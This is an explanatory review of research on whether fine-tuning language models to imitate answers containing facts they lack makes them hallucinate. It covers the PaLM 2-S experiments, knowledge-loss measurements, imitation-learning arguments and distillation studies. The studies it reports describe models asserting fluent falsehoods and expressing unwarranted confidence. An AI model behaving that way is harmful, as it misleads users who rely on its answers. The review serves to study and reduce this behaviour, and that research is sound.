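# Does training language models to imitate answers beyond their knowledge make them confabulate?

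## Fine-tuning by imitation, and what counts as confabulation

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts, which researchers call hallucinating. One suspected cause is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage of training in which a model learns to reproduce answers written by people or other models. Some of those answers contain facts the model does not have, so learning to produce them might teach it to supply plausible specifics even when it has no basis for them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) called this a common conjecture and designed a controlled experiment to study it. Two competing explanations are that learning new facts damages a model's memory of old ones, and that most hallucinations have causes outside SFT.

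### How imitation enters training

Training starts with a very large collection of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to assign a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model and supplies most of the facts a language model can state. A base model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as in a list of quiz questions. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model replies that the capital is Paris.

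SFT keeps the objective of pre-training and changes the text. Each training example pairs a prompt with a target, the answer the model is to reproduce. As Lambert explains, developers mask the prompt, so that only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss, the number that training drives down. A tutorial, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), writes the loss as

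$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is everything before it, and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gives to that token.

Suppose the prompt asks where a place named Benedict is and the target is "Hubbard County". If the model already gives "Hubbard" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.001, it adds about 6.9, and the correction is also much stronger because the gradient on the token's score grows with one minus its probability. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so raising the probability of "Hubbard" lowers the total probability of the alternatives, which include the opening of "I don't know". The formula treats tokens that carry facts the same way as tokens that carry grammar or politeness, and it doesn't take into account whether the model had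 any basis for the fact.

This is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning: collect an expert's demonstrations and make them as probable as possible under the model. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, identified its weak point, which is that the demonstrator may know things the model does not. Someone who writes "Hubbard County" has looked it up or grew up nearby, and the training example preserves only the words. Gao puts the consequence in terms of an identity from probability theory,

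$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

in which $x$ is the demonstrator's output and $h$ the information behind it. Drawing an output from the left-hand side is equivalent to guessing $h$ from prior expectations and then acting as though one had observed it. For Benedict, that means picking a likely county and stating it in the demonstrator's assured tone.

The argument describes an ideal imitator, and it also implies that a model that knows more than its demonstrators would learn to be too hesitant. It suggests that a few honest "I don't know" answers in the training data will not be enough to fix the problem, because they reflect what the demonstrator doesn't know rather than what the model doesn't know. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) describes a related fault in systems that act by predicting an expert's next action. When the expert was guided by factors hidden from the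 system, the system mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task. A language model would make a similar mistake if it guessed a county and then based its next sentence on that guess as if someone who knew had written it.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) argues that SFT deserves special suspicion, even though pre-training is also imitation, because SFT shapes when a model answers, in how much detail and with how much confidence. A factual target trains the model to answer in a certain manner as well as to produce particular facts. Only experiments can show whether that manner carries over to questions the model cannot answer.

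The answers a model is trained to imitate can also reflect more skill than the model has. Gao gives the example of a person who is quick at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator. A model that imitates this person will learn to use one just as rarely, even if it is worse at arithmetic. The evidence considered here concerns factual claims, not mismatches of skill or style, which raise separate questions. Becker and colleagues set the same limit.

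### Measuring what a model does not know

To test the conjecture, researchers have to sort facts by whether the base model has them before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues did this by questioning the model repeatedly, a procedure they named SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They took their facts from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the database Wikidata into short questions with short answers. They put four solved examples of the same type before each question to show the model the format, and they used ten different sets of examples. With each set they collected one greedy answer, for which the model outputs its most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, for which tokens are chosen partly by chance. They then categorized each fact by how many of the 170 answers to its question matched the reference answer.

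| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Example | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | some correct, some wrong | any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist |
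| Unknown | none correct | none correct | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County |

A few solved examples, each with a definite answer, were enough to make Google's base model PaLM 2-S guess before any SFT. For Toledo District, which is in Belize, its greedy answers included Belmopan, the national capital, alongside Punta Gorda. For Scott McGrew they included film director and actor, and "journalist" appeared only among the samples. For Benedict the model produced Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. So a guess from a fine-tuned model does not by itself show that fine-tuning taught the model to guess. Showing that requires a comparison with the base model, or with a model that had different fine-tuning data.

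36% of the facts in the dataset were Unknown to PaLM 2-S and 24% were HighlyKnown. From here on, a fact is known if the base model can produce it when questioned this way, and unknown if it never does.

The label is fairly trustworthy for short answers. After fine-tuning, models still got no more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, as one would expect if the facts really were missing. Automatic scoring introduces some error. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that their program had marked wrong, 90 were wrong, and the others were paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail. A category that requires only one correct answer in 160 tries presumably also includes some lucky guesses, especially on questions about someone's occupation, where a few answers cover many people.

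A model may also store a fact it never produces. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, took 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to tell right answers from wrong ones. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not generated it once. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports a similar problem in larger systems. Failures to recall facts that the model encodes accounted for more than 70% of the errors of GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model. The label "unknown" therefore describes only what a model outputs. Some training answers that seem to require the model to invent a fact may instead train it to retrieve one it has stored, and any experiment that relies on the label will mix the two to some degree.

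Real fine-tuning data consist mostly of paragraphs, which SliCK does not handle. Becker and colleagues adapted the idea by splitting each target into single claims. For every claim that depends on knowledge, a helper model writes five questions and the base model answers each of them twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions draw a supporting answer and no more than two draw a contradicting one. The researchers applied this test to 3,468 examples from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations, using Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B-Base as the base model. The test classed 79.4% of the claims as known, so the model could not reliably recall about a fifth of what ordinary fine-tuning data would have trained it to assert.

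### Two errors that share a name

Knowledge loss occurs when a model answers a question correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. For example, a model might always name Vincenzo Bellini as the composer of the opera *Norma*, but name Gaetano Donizetti after its developers fine-tune it on several thousand facts about obscure composers.

Suppose a user asks the fine-tuned model where a minor nineteenth-century botanist was born, a question the base model could never answer. If the fine-tuned model replies "Uppsala" when it could have replied "I don't know", it is answering beyond its knowledge.

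Both replies are fluent and false, and the literature often calls both hallucinations. Some researchers specify which they mean. Gekhman and colleagues count only failures on questions the model could answer after pre-training. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same definition in a footnote and uses only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts to sharpen the contrast. Readers who skip the footnote may mistake a result about errors like the one on *Norma* for a result about errors like the one on the botanist.

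In the main runs of the 2024 experiments, the model answers every test question, and each answer is either right or wrong. Answers about unknown facts stay wrong regardless of the training, so any difference in score between two fine-tuned models comes almost entirely from facts the base model knew. A model that had become much more willing to guess about obscure botanists would get the same score as before. Becker and colleagues, by contrast, count refusals and check each claim in long answers about people and other subjects, so their results reflect what a model does when it doesn't know the answer.

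Much of the disagreement over whether SFT causes hallucination depends on whether a study measures answering beyond knowledge, which Gao's argument predicts, or knowledge loss, which results from damage to stored facts. Strong evidence for one can have no bearing on the other, and a training method that protects stored facts may do nothing to stop a model from answering beyond its knowledge.

However, the same error can have different causes. A model that had learned to give any plausible answer might also get *Norma* wrong, even if it still stored the answer, Bellini. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fail on a known fact because it has forgotten the answer, or because it still encodes some of it and hallucinates anyway, and they treat these cases together. Prompts can also cause errors. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues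 (2024) took questions that a model answered correctly on every attempt and changed the text around them, sometimes only by asking for factual answers and sometimes by adding examples with false ones. Between 4% and 24% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, the dataset and the change, with no further training. Anyone who measures knowledge loss therefore has to make sure that training caused the errors, and not a new prompt.

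### Hallucination or confabulation

Some authors would not use the word "hallucination" for language models. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing incorrect details without recognising them as incorrect. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, collect further reasons to prefer it: the word is more considerate of people with mental disorders, it implies no malice, and it also applies to healthy people, who fill in details when they reconstruct a memory.

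The term "confabulation" also carries assumptions. People who confabulate usually believe what they say, as *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* points out, and they are filling a gap in their memory of their own lives. Applying the word to a model can suggest that the model believes its statements and could have chosen to lie instead. Smith and colleagues recognise that the term may seem to treat models as human, but they think it is still worth using.

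Technical writers have given "confabulation" contradictory meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) uses it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal et al., 2026), which shares an author, Yarin Gal, with the earlier paper, reserves the word for errors that persist through every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting tried. The sotorasib error would not qualify, because some attempts succeed, and would instead be what the 2026 paper calls a semantic illusion.

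The meaning of "hallucination" is hardly more settled. Kim and colleagues reviewed the text-based papers with the word in their titles at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They surveyed 24 of the first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four said their own work had done so.

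Neither "hallucination" nor "confabulation" is an ideal term, so it is safer to use "hallucination", the broader one, for models. Here it means a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported, and it does not imply that the model perceives anything. "Confabulation" means a false account that a person gives without intending to deceive. This report applies it to models only where the comparison with people is being tested.

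## What happens when fine-tuning includes facts the model does not know

All the rival explanations try to account for a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. They repeatedly fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model now several generations old, on sets of short questions and answers. The sets were the same size and covered the same subjects, but differed in how many of the answers the base model already knew. Unknown facts did little harm before the model learned them. Once it had memorised them, it failed many more of the questions it could answer before fine-tuning.

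### How the experiment isolated unknown facts

The questions covered 12 relations, or kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a band's record label. Every training set held 6,142 examples. The researchers varied the percentage of Unknown facts between sets but kept the mix of relations constant, so a set with more Unknown facts did not also contain more questions about record labels. They removed training examples that overlapped with the test, so the model had to answer test questions from what it had learned in pre-training.

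They decided against using invented facts, which no model can know. Facts about invented people are unusual, because a new fact normally involves a name the model has already seen. A false claim about a real person may contradict something the model knows. Training it to say that Barack Obama was born in London, for example, would test how it responds to a correction.

The researchers trained the model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which time it reproduced every training answer. After each epoch, they measured its accuracy on a separate development set. Accuracy usually peaked between the fifth and tenth epochs, where a developer using early stopping would halt. Comparing the model at that point with the model after 50 epochs helps separate the effect of seeing unknown facts from the effect of memorising them.

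### Slow learning, late harm

At the early-stopping point, the model had learned most of the known facts in its training set but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. It presumably learns known facts faster because it only has to learn to produce what it already stores.

A training set with more unknown facts has fewer known ones, so a model trained on it might score lower only because it saw fewer known facts. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the unknown examples from each set and trained on the remainder. With early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference to the scores. After 50 epochs, models trained on the full sets did worse than those trained on the filtered sets, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts.

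Long training alone did not cause this damage. The filtered sets were smaller, so 50 epochs meant fewer updates to the model, but a full-sized set of HighlyKnown facts also left accuracy nearly unchanged. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly at early stopping and after 50 epochs.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
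|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

Training on Unknown facts alone lowered overall test accuracy by 11.7 points, mostly because of losses on the facts the model had known best. Accuracy on HighlyKnown facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. These facts make up just under a quarter of the test, so this drop lowered overall accuracy by about nine points. Losses on MaybeKnown facts lowered it by another four, and small gains on the other two categories offset some of the decline.

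The most striking figures come from an extreme training mixture, though. With the natural mixture, in which roughly a third of the facts are unknown, training for 50 epochs lowered accuracy by 1.7 points overall and by 2.5 points on HighlyKnown facts. Training on facts the model barely knew (the WeaklyKnown row) also did harm, so the harm does not begin sharply at the line between known and unknown.

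### A linear estimate of the damage

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear regression, fitted to readings taken after every epoch on all the mixtures:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of examples in the training set, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Accuracy is in percentage points. Learning a known example raises accuracy about as much as learning an unknown one lowers it.

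For a training set that is half known and half unknown to the model, the formula gives 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or about 40.6%, when the model has learned only the known half. When it has learned both halves, the formula also subtracts 8.3 × 0.5, which gives 36.4%.

The fit is approximate. For the half-and-half set, the researchers measured 43.0% accuracy at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The formula's predictions are more than two percentage points too low at both stages, but it predicts the size of the drop almost exactly. For the set with only Unknown facts, it predicts 28.6% at the end, but the measured accuracy was 25.8%. The regression explains 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86), although successive epochs of one training run resemble each other, so the readings provide less evidence than the same number of independent readings would.

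### Transfer to other kinds of question

Unknown facts in the training data also lowered accuracy on relations absent from training, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the relations used in training. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on seven relations, including who owns a company, who wrote a book and who founded an organisation. They had held back 12 but discarded five that were too close to the training questions, such as "Where did X die?", which resembles "Where was X born?" For the remaining seven, the same kind of regression gave smaller coefficients, 3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones, with an R² of 0.95.

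So learning where obscure places are can make a model worse at naming founders. The researchers inferred that the model had probably learned to give answers with no grounding in what it knows. This transfer between kinds of fact is evidence against any explanation in which new facts disturb only old facts of the same kind. But it is weaker evidence for a learned behaviour than it may look, because widespread damage to stored facts would also lower accuracy on the seven relations.

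The main experiment could not separate these possibilities because it gave the model no option to abstain and used accuracy as a proxy for hallucination. Accuracy does not measure whether a model answers beyond its knowledge. The researchers tested only short answers, and they used a single model because sorting the facts had already taken more than 15 million model runs.

### The same loss in other models

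Later researchers have found the loss in several other models. Kaplan and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small model, fine-tuning it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they left the unknown facts out. Two larger models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, ended 11 to 12 points below the level they kept when trained on known facts alone, and lost 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown facts.

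The one exception was WeaklyKnown facts, which the base model never gives as its first choice. On these, the small Qwen model did better after training on the mixture (about 14%) than after training on HighlyKnown facts alone (4% to 5%). PaLM also did better on WeaklyKnown questions after 50 epochs on Unknown facts (12.2%) than after 50 epochs on HighlyKnown ones (8.5%). Perhaps training on unfamiliar answers makes a model less likely to give its original first choice, which helps only when that choice is wrong.

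In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people so that they could control what the model knew. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B further pre-training on the biographies of 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of those 2,000 and tested it on the other 1,000. When they replaced the training questions about universities with questions about people whose biographies the model had not seen, accuracy on universities fell from 44.2% to 17.9%. Replacing the birth-year questions in the same way cut accuracy on birth years from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the attributes whose training questions were unchanged never fell by more than about three points.

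Gekhman and colleagues used real facts to avoid an objection that applies to experiments with invented people. Dang and colleagues therefore repeated their own experiment with questions from EntityQuestions and found the same pattern. The loss on the affected kind of fact was about eleven times as large as the loss on the other kinds in training. They also confirmed their main findings on models with up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training.

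Their results cover a case the PaLM experiment did not test, because that experiment kept the share of unknown facts the same in every relation. Performance on a kind of fact fell more when all the training examples of that kind were unknown, even if there were few of them, than when some were known. A fine-tuning set with a low overall share of unknown facts could therefore still do harm if they all concerned one topic, such as a company's new products.

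### Whether the harm waits for memorisation

The 2024 finding that unknown facts are nearly harmless with early stopping has held up less well than the study's other results. Dang and colleagues got their large losses after only three epochs, a typical length in practice. *From Parameters to Prompts* (Gong, Huang and Liang, 2025) compared models fine-tuned only on known facts with models fine-tuned only on unknown ones. With early stopping, Llama 3.1-8B scored 40.3% on EntityQuestions after training on known facts and 28.3% after training on unknown facts. Training to convergence widened that 12-point gap by less than two points. In the 2024 study, which used PaLM, the gap between training on HighlyKnown and Unknown facts grew from 3 points at early stopping to 14 at the end of training.

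These two studies do not quite contradict the finding of neutrality, because both replaced known examples with unknown ones. Some of the gap must come from the model's having less practice on known examples, an explanation that Gekhman and colleagues' filtered sets were designed to rule out. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Fine-tuning on new individuals quickly lowered performance on individuals learned in pre-training, while the model took longer to learn the new facts. Mixing old facts back into the training data helped only partly. In Kaplan and colleagues' runs, by contrast, the decline in performance kept pace with the learning of new facts, as it had in PaLM. Early stopping probably reduces the damage in many settings, but the evidence doesn't show that it always will.

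Unknown facts make knowledge loss much worse, but fine-tuning can cause some loss without them, and the amount depends on the model. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on MaybeKnown facts alone, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Of 34,426 facts that had been HighlyKnown to Qwen2-7B, 3,192 (about 9%) fell below even MaybeKnown. When the researchers retested the untrained model, no HighlyKnown fact fell that far by chance. Llama 3-8B lost only about 1%. Qwen2's accuracy also fell from a peak of 33.0% to 30.5% over 25 epochs, whereas Gekhman and colleagues had seen almost no decline with such data.

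The effect also occurs outside SFT. Dang and colleagues used the same questions and answers for further pre-training, and accuracy again fell on the kind of fact that was new. The drop was mild when training took few steps. When they cut the batch size from 16 to 1, so that the model updated its weights far more often, accuracy on birth years was 1.9% after training on unknown birth years and 41.9% after training on known ones.

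### How far it spreads and whether it can be undone

The damage in the PaLM experiment may have spread to new relations partly because the questions were phrased similarly. All the questions in EntityQuestions are short and built from templates. Dang and colleagues trained their model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is an odd number, and then tested it on rewritten versions. Some versions kept most of the words but changed the meaning, for instance by asking whether the year is even, while others kept the meaning but used very different words. Accuracy fell by 17% to 19% on questions with similar wording and by only 6% to 7% on those with different wording, and whether the meaning had changed made little difference.

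The effect did not carry over to a very different test. Gong and colleagues gave their models, fine-tuned on EntityQuestions, the MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. At early stopping, Llama scored 67.1% after training on known facts and 66.1% after training on unknown ones. One version of another model, Mistral 7B, did slightly better after training on unknown facts. A general habit of ungrounded answering might have been expected to lower exam scores too, although multiple-choice questions list the right answer among the options and so leave less room for invention.

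Gong and colleagues also recovered much of the lost accuracy on EntityQuestions by putting solved examples before the question, some with the reasoning written out. The accuracy of the Llama model trained on unknown facts rose from 28.3% to 41.6%, within two points of the one trained on known facts. They reported whichever of three sets of examples worked best for the model trained on unknown facts, which favours a narrow gap between the two models. For models trained and tested on MMLU, the examples widened the gap for Llama but narrowed it for the base version of Mistral. Still, facts that a model can recall with a better prompt had not been erased. Gekhman and colleagues sorted their facts using solved examples but tested the fine-tuned model without any, so solved examples might also have recovered some of PaLM's apparent losses.

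The evidence for longer answers is more limited. Gong and colleagues also had Llama write biographies and scored the share of claims that were correct. The model trained on known facts scored less than three points higher than the one trained on unknown facts, both at early stopping and at convergence. Training from early stopping to convergence lowered both models' scores by about nine points. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, and its accuracy on facts held out from training ended 2.6 points below the base model's. They compared this run with training methods that limit new learning, rather than with training on data free of unknown facts, so the result is less direct evidence that unknown facts caused the drop. Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims in otherwise identical instruction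 data and reproduced the harmful effect of unknown claims, in a study that also let models decline to answer.

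## The view that imitation teaches a model to answer without knowing

Gekhman and colleagues inferred that unknown facts had taught PaLM to give answers not based on what it knows. Other researchers had proposed this explanation before anyone ran the experiment. Gao made the general argument in 2021, and in 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg applied it to SFT. In their view, training a model to produce thousands of specifics it has no basis for teaches it to produce specifics whether or not it knows them. The model could therefore hallucinate more even if all the answers it was trained on are true.

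### Acting on information the model lacks

In Gao's main example in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a demonstrator with more common sense than the model rarely needs to ask for missing information. A model that imitates the demonstrator asks just as rarely, although it needs to ask more often. It guesses the missing information $h$ and acts on the guess, which is the same fault as stating a likely county for Benedict.

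Imitation can make a model's sentences overconfident without making its probabilities overconfident. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to four counties for Benedict. A perfect imitator would name each county a quarter of the time, without hedging. Its probabilities would accurately reflect its uncertainty, but a user would see only one confident reply with a one-in-four chance of being right. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result for a student model that learns to match a teacher with access to extra context. Under one common training loss, the optimal student matches the teacher's behaviour averaged over the contexts the teacher might have seen, which can make the student less certain.

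In theory, developers could avoid the problem by putting everything the demonstrator knew into the prompt. Gao considered this impractical because people leave so much implicit, and because the model guesses anything the developers forget, without any sign that something is missing. Gao also did not expect the problem to go away in more capable models, since the imitation objective never rewards calibration (confidence that matches the chance of being right). Reinforcement learning does reward it, because it scores the model's own answers and overconfidence lowers the score, although a badly designed score creates other problems.

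Ortega and colleagues analysed a related error in *Shaking the foundations* with a game involving two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from recordings of the expert, but isn't told where the prize is, guesses, opening each box with probability ½. In every recording the opened box held the prize, so once the model has opened a box, it predicts a prize with certainty, though the correct probability is still ½. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as if the expert had made it.

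The remedy is to treat the model's choice as an intervention, which causal theory writes with the operator "do". If $\theta$ is the location of the prize and $a$ is the box the model opens, then

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$$

so opening a box at random tells the model nothing about where the prize was. A language model that simply predicts the next token makes no such distinction. It conditions on the words it has just written in the same way as on the words the user wrote.

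Ortega and colleagues do not object to guessing the hidden facts and acting on the guess. This is Thompson sampling, an established method for making decisions under uncertainty, and it works because the agent sees the results of its actions and updates. A model that answers a factual question usually gets no such feedback, so nothing corrects its guess. They add that the problem shrinks when the input contains enough information to reveal what the expert knew.

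Neither argument applies only to SFT. Pre-training is also imitation, and Gao pointed to GPT-2 and GPT-3 as models that already hallucinated for this reason. Anyone who blames SFT in particular has to explain what it adds beyond pre-training.

### What fine-tuning might add

According to The Decoder, Schulman said in a 2023 talk that a model builds up a kind of knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, in pre-training. Fine-tuning then teaches the model a function that reads from this graph and outputs an answer. If the model is trained to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for the genre of *Star Wars*, the graph already contains that fact, and the model learns to report what it stores. But if it is trained to answer "Solo" when asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and it has never encountered the film, it learns to answer when the graph doesn't contain the answer.

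The example is apt because the title is easy to guess from the question. A model can lower its loss on such questions by using hints in the wording, and the same strategy produces plausible errors when the hints mislead.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out Schulman's argument at greater length. He limited it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, such as what commonly causes flu, and excluded requests to write fiction or to summarise or translate a supplied text. If the model knows the answer, SFT strengthens the link between the question and what the model stores, and this should carry over to other questions. If the model does not know the answer, SFT still links the question to that answer. The model may memorise that one pair, which Goldberg considered harmless but not very useful. If it instead generalises, as developers want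 it to, it learns to make things up.

Goldberg wrote that this argument "provably holds". It does show that when a model is trained on answers it doesn't know, the generalisation developers normally want would teach it to invent answers. It doesn't show how often models generalise in this way instead of memorising the answers. The PaLM experiment also casts doubt on the claim that memorising is harmless, because the model's accuracy on known facts fell as it memorised unknown ones. That was a loss of knowledge, though, not the invention that concerned Goldberg.

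One reader replied to the essay that OpenAI's data contradicted it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, includes the chart this reader cited. It shows that GPT-3 hallucinated less after SFT on answers written by contractors, and less than the versions that were then trained with reinforcement learning. Another reader answered that the chart pools models of different sizes, and that only the largest model hallucinated less with SFT than with reinforcement learning.

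More importantly, the chart counts information that a model made up on "closed domain tasks like summarization", where the prompt supplies the text and the model should add nothing to it. Goldberg had explicitly excluded such tasks and thought SFT worked well for them. In these tasks, the input already contains what the demonstrator knew, so the model has no missing $h$ to guess. The result refutes the blanket claim that SFT makes models hallucinate more, but it doesn't show what a model does when it must answer from memory and doesn't know the answer. The InstructGPT paper also reports small gains on TruthfulQA, a question set that tests truthfulness without a supplied text, but those gains are for models that had also gone through reinforcement learning.

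Other readers objected to the idea of a fixed graph with a small function on top. They argued that fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model, so training on "Solo" also stores the fact, and a model that later repeats it is not inventing anything. They added that pre-training works the same way and does not teach models to lie.

The objection is correct about the questions used in training, since PaLM eventually reproduced every answer in its training set. Goldberg, however, was worried about other questions. PaLM also learned unknown facts slowly, so for much of its training it was being trained to give answers it had not yet stored. The comparison with pre-training doesn't remove the worry either, because Gao argues that pre-training has the same fault.

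The objection also implies that updating every weight should be safer than updating a few. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and other base models on general instruction data, either by changing all the weights or with LoRA, and compared the results with the base models token by token. LoRA mainly changed roughly the first 5% of a sentence's tokens, and the rest was mostly what the base model would have written. Full fine-tuning changed the whole sentence and made the answers less factual. When a fully fine-tuned model made a mistake, the wrong words had often come from training examples about similar concepts.

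This is evidence that models can apply new material to questions where it doesn't belong, even when nothing in training prevents them from storing it properly. It doesn't show that the models had become more prone to guess. A model that confuses two diseases because their training examples were alike may be retrieving the wrong fact rather than guessing.

### Learning from a stronger model

Developers often fine-tune a small model on a larger model's answers because they are cheap and well written. Goldberg and Schulman both expected this to encourage hallucination, since the larger model's answers can contain facts the small model doesn't know. If the larger model answers "I don't know" to a question the small one could have answered, the small model instead learns to withhold what it knows.

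Early imitations of ChatGPT seemed to fit the prediction. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that they picked up its style and instruction-following but improved much less in factual accuracy, and that crowd workers had trouble seeing the difference. However, the imitations were smaller models that knew less to begin with, so they would have made more factual errors than ChatGPT even if imitation did no harm. A fair test has to compare copies of the same small model trained on answers from different sources.

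Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, ran such a test with two of Meta's LLaMA models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. They asked both models trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. If a model answered correctly, its answer became the training target; otherwise, the target was "I don't know". Each model produced a training set that matched its own knowledge and contained no deliberate falsehoods. Wee and Baghdadi then fine-tuned the smaller model on each set separately and tested it on 17,524 new questions after each of five epochs. The table shows the average of the five results for each set.

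| Source of the training answers | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7-billion model itself | 704 | 7,043 | 9,777 |
| The 13-billion model | 1,491 | 7,830 | 8,202 |

The small model gave more wrong answers at every epoch when trained on the larger model's answers than when trained on its own. The increase ranged from 44% to 234% and averaged 125%. The small model also gave more correct answers, since it attempted about 1,570 more questions on average and got half of them right. These extra answers were much less reliable than those of the model trained on its own answers, which was right on 91% of the questions it attempted.

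The larger model got more questions right, so its training set contained fewer "I don't know" targets, as Wee and Baghdadi acknowledge. A small model trained on that set might answer more readily just because it saw fewer refusals, regardless of which questions they were attached to. This explanation is simpler than a mismatch of knowledge. Testing the two separately requires keeping the number of refusals constant and changing which questions they are attached to.

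*FLAME* (2024), a study of how to make fine-tuned models more factual, warns that good answers from any source other than the model itself may contain facts the model lacks. The mismatch can therefore arise even when the teacher is neither human nor larger than the model.

Some newer training methods come close to isolating Gao's hidden $h$. In on-policy self-distillation, a model answers a question unaided, and a copy of the model that has seen extra material, such as a correct solution, scores each token of the answer. Training makes the unaided model's predictions more like the copy's. The two start with the same knowledge and differ only in what they have been shown. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, asked models trained this way to state how confident they were. On science questions, one version of the method raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B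 from 31.0% to 49.1% and its average stated confidence from 0.897 to 0.972.

The model was already badly overconfident, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank from 59 points to 48. Stronger evidence comes from what happened when Zhang and colleagues replaced the stated confidence in the training target with the model's actual success rate over repeated attempts at the same question. Average confidence fell to 0.382, about 12 points below accuracy. The model had been learning to express certainty that only the copy with the extra material could justify. Unlike the ordinary SFT loss, theirs penalises a model for spreading its probability over answers the informed copy rules out, so it can make the model's probabilities overconfident as well as its wording.

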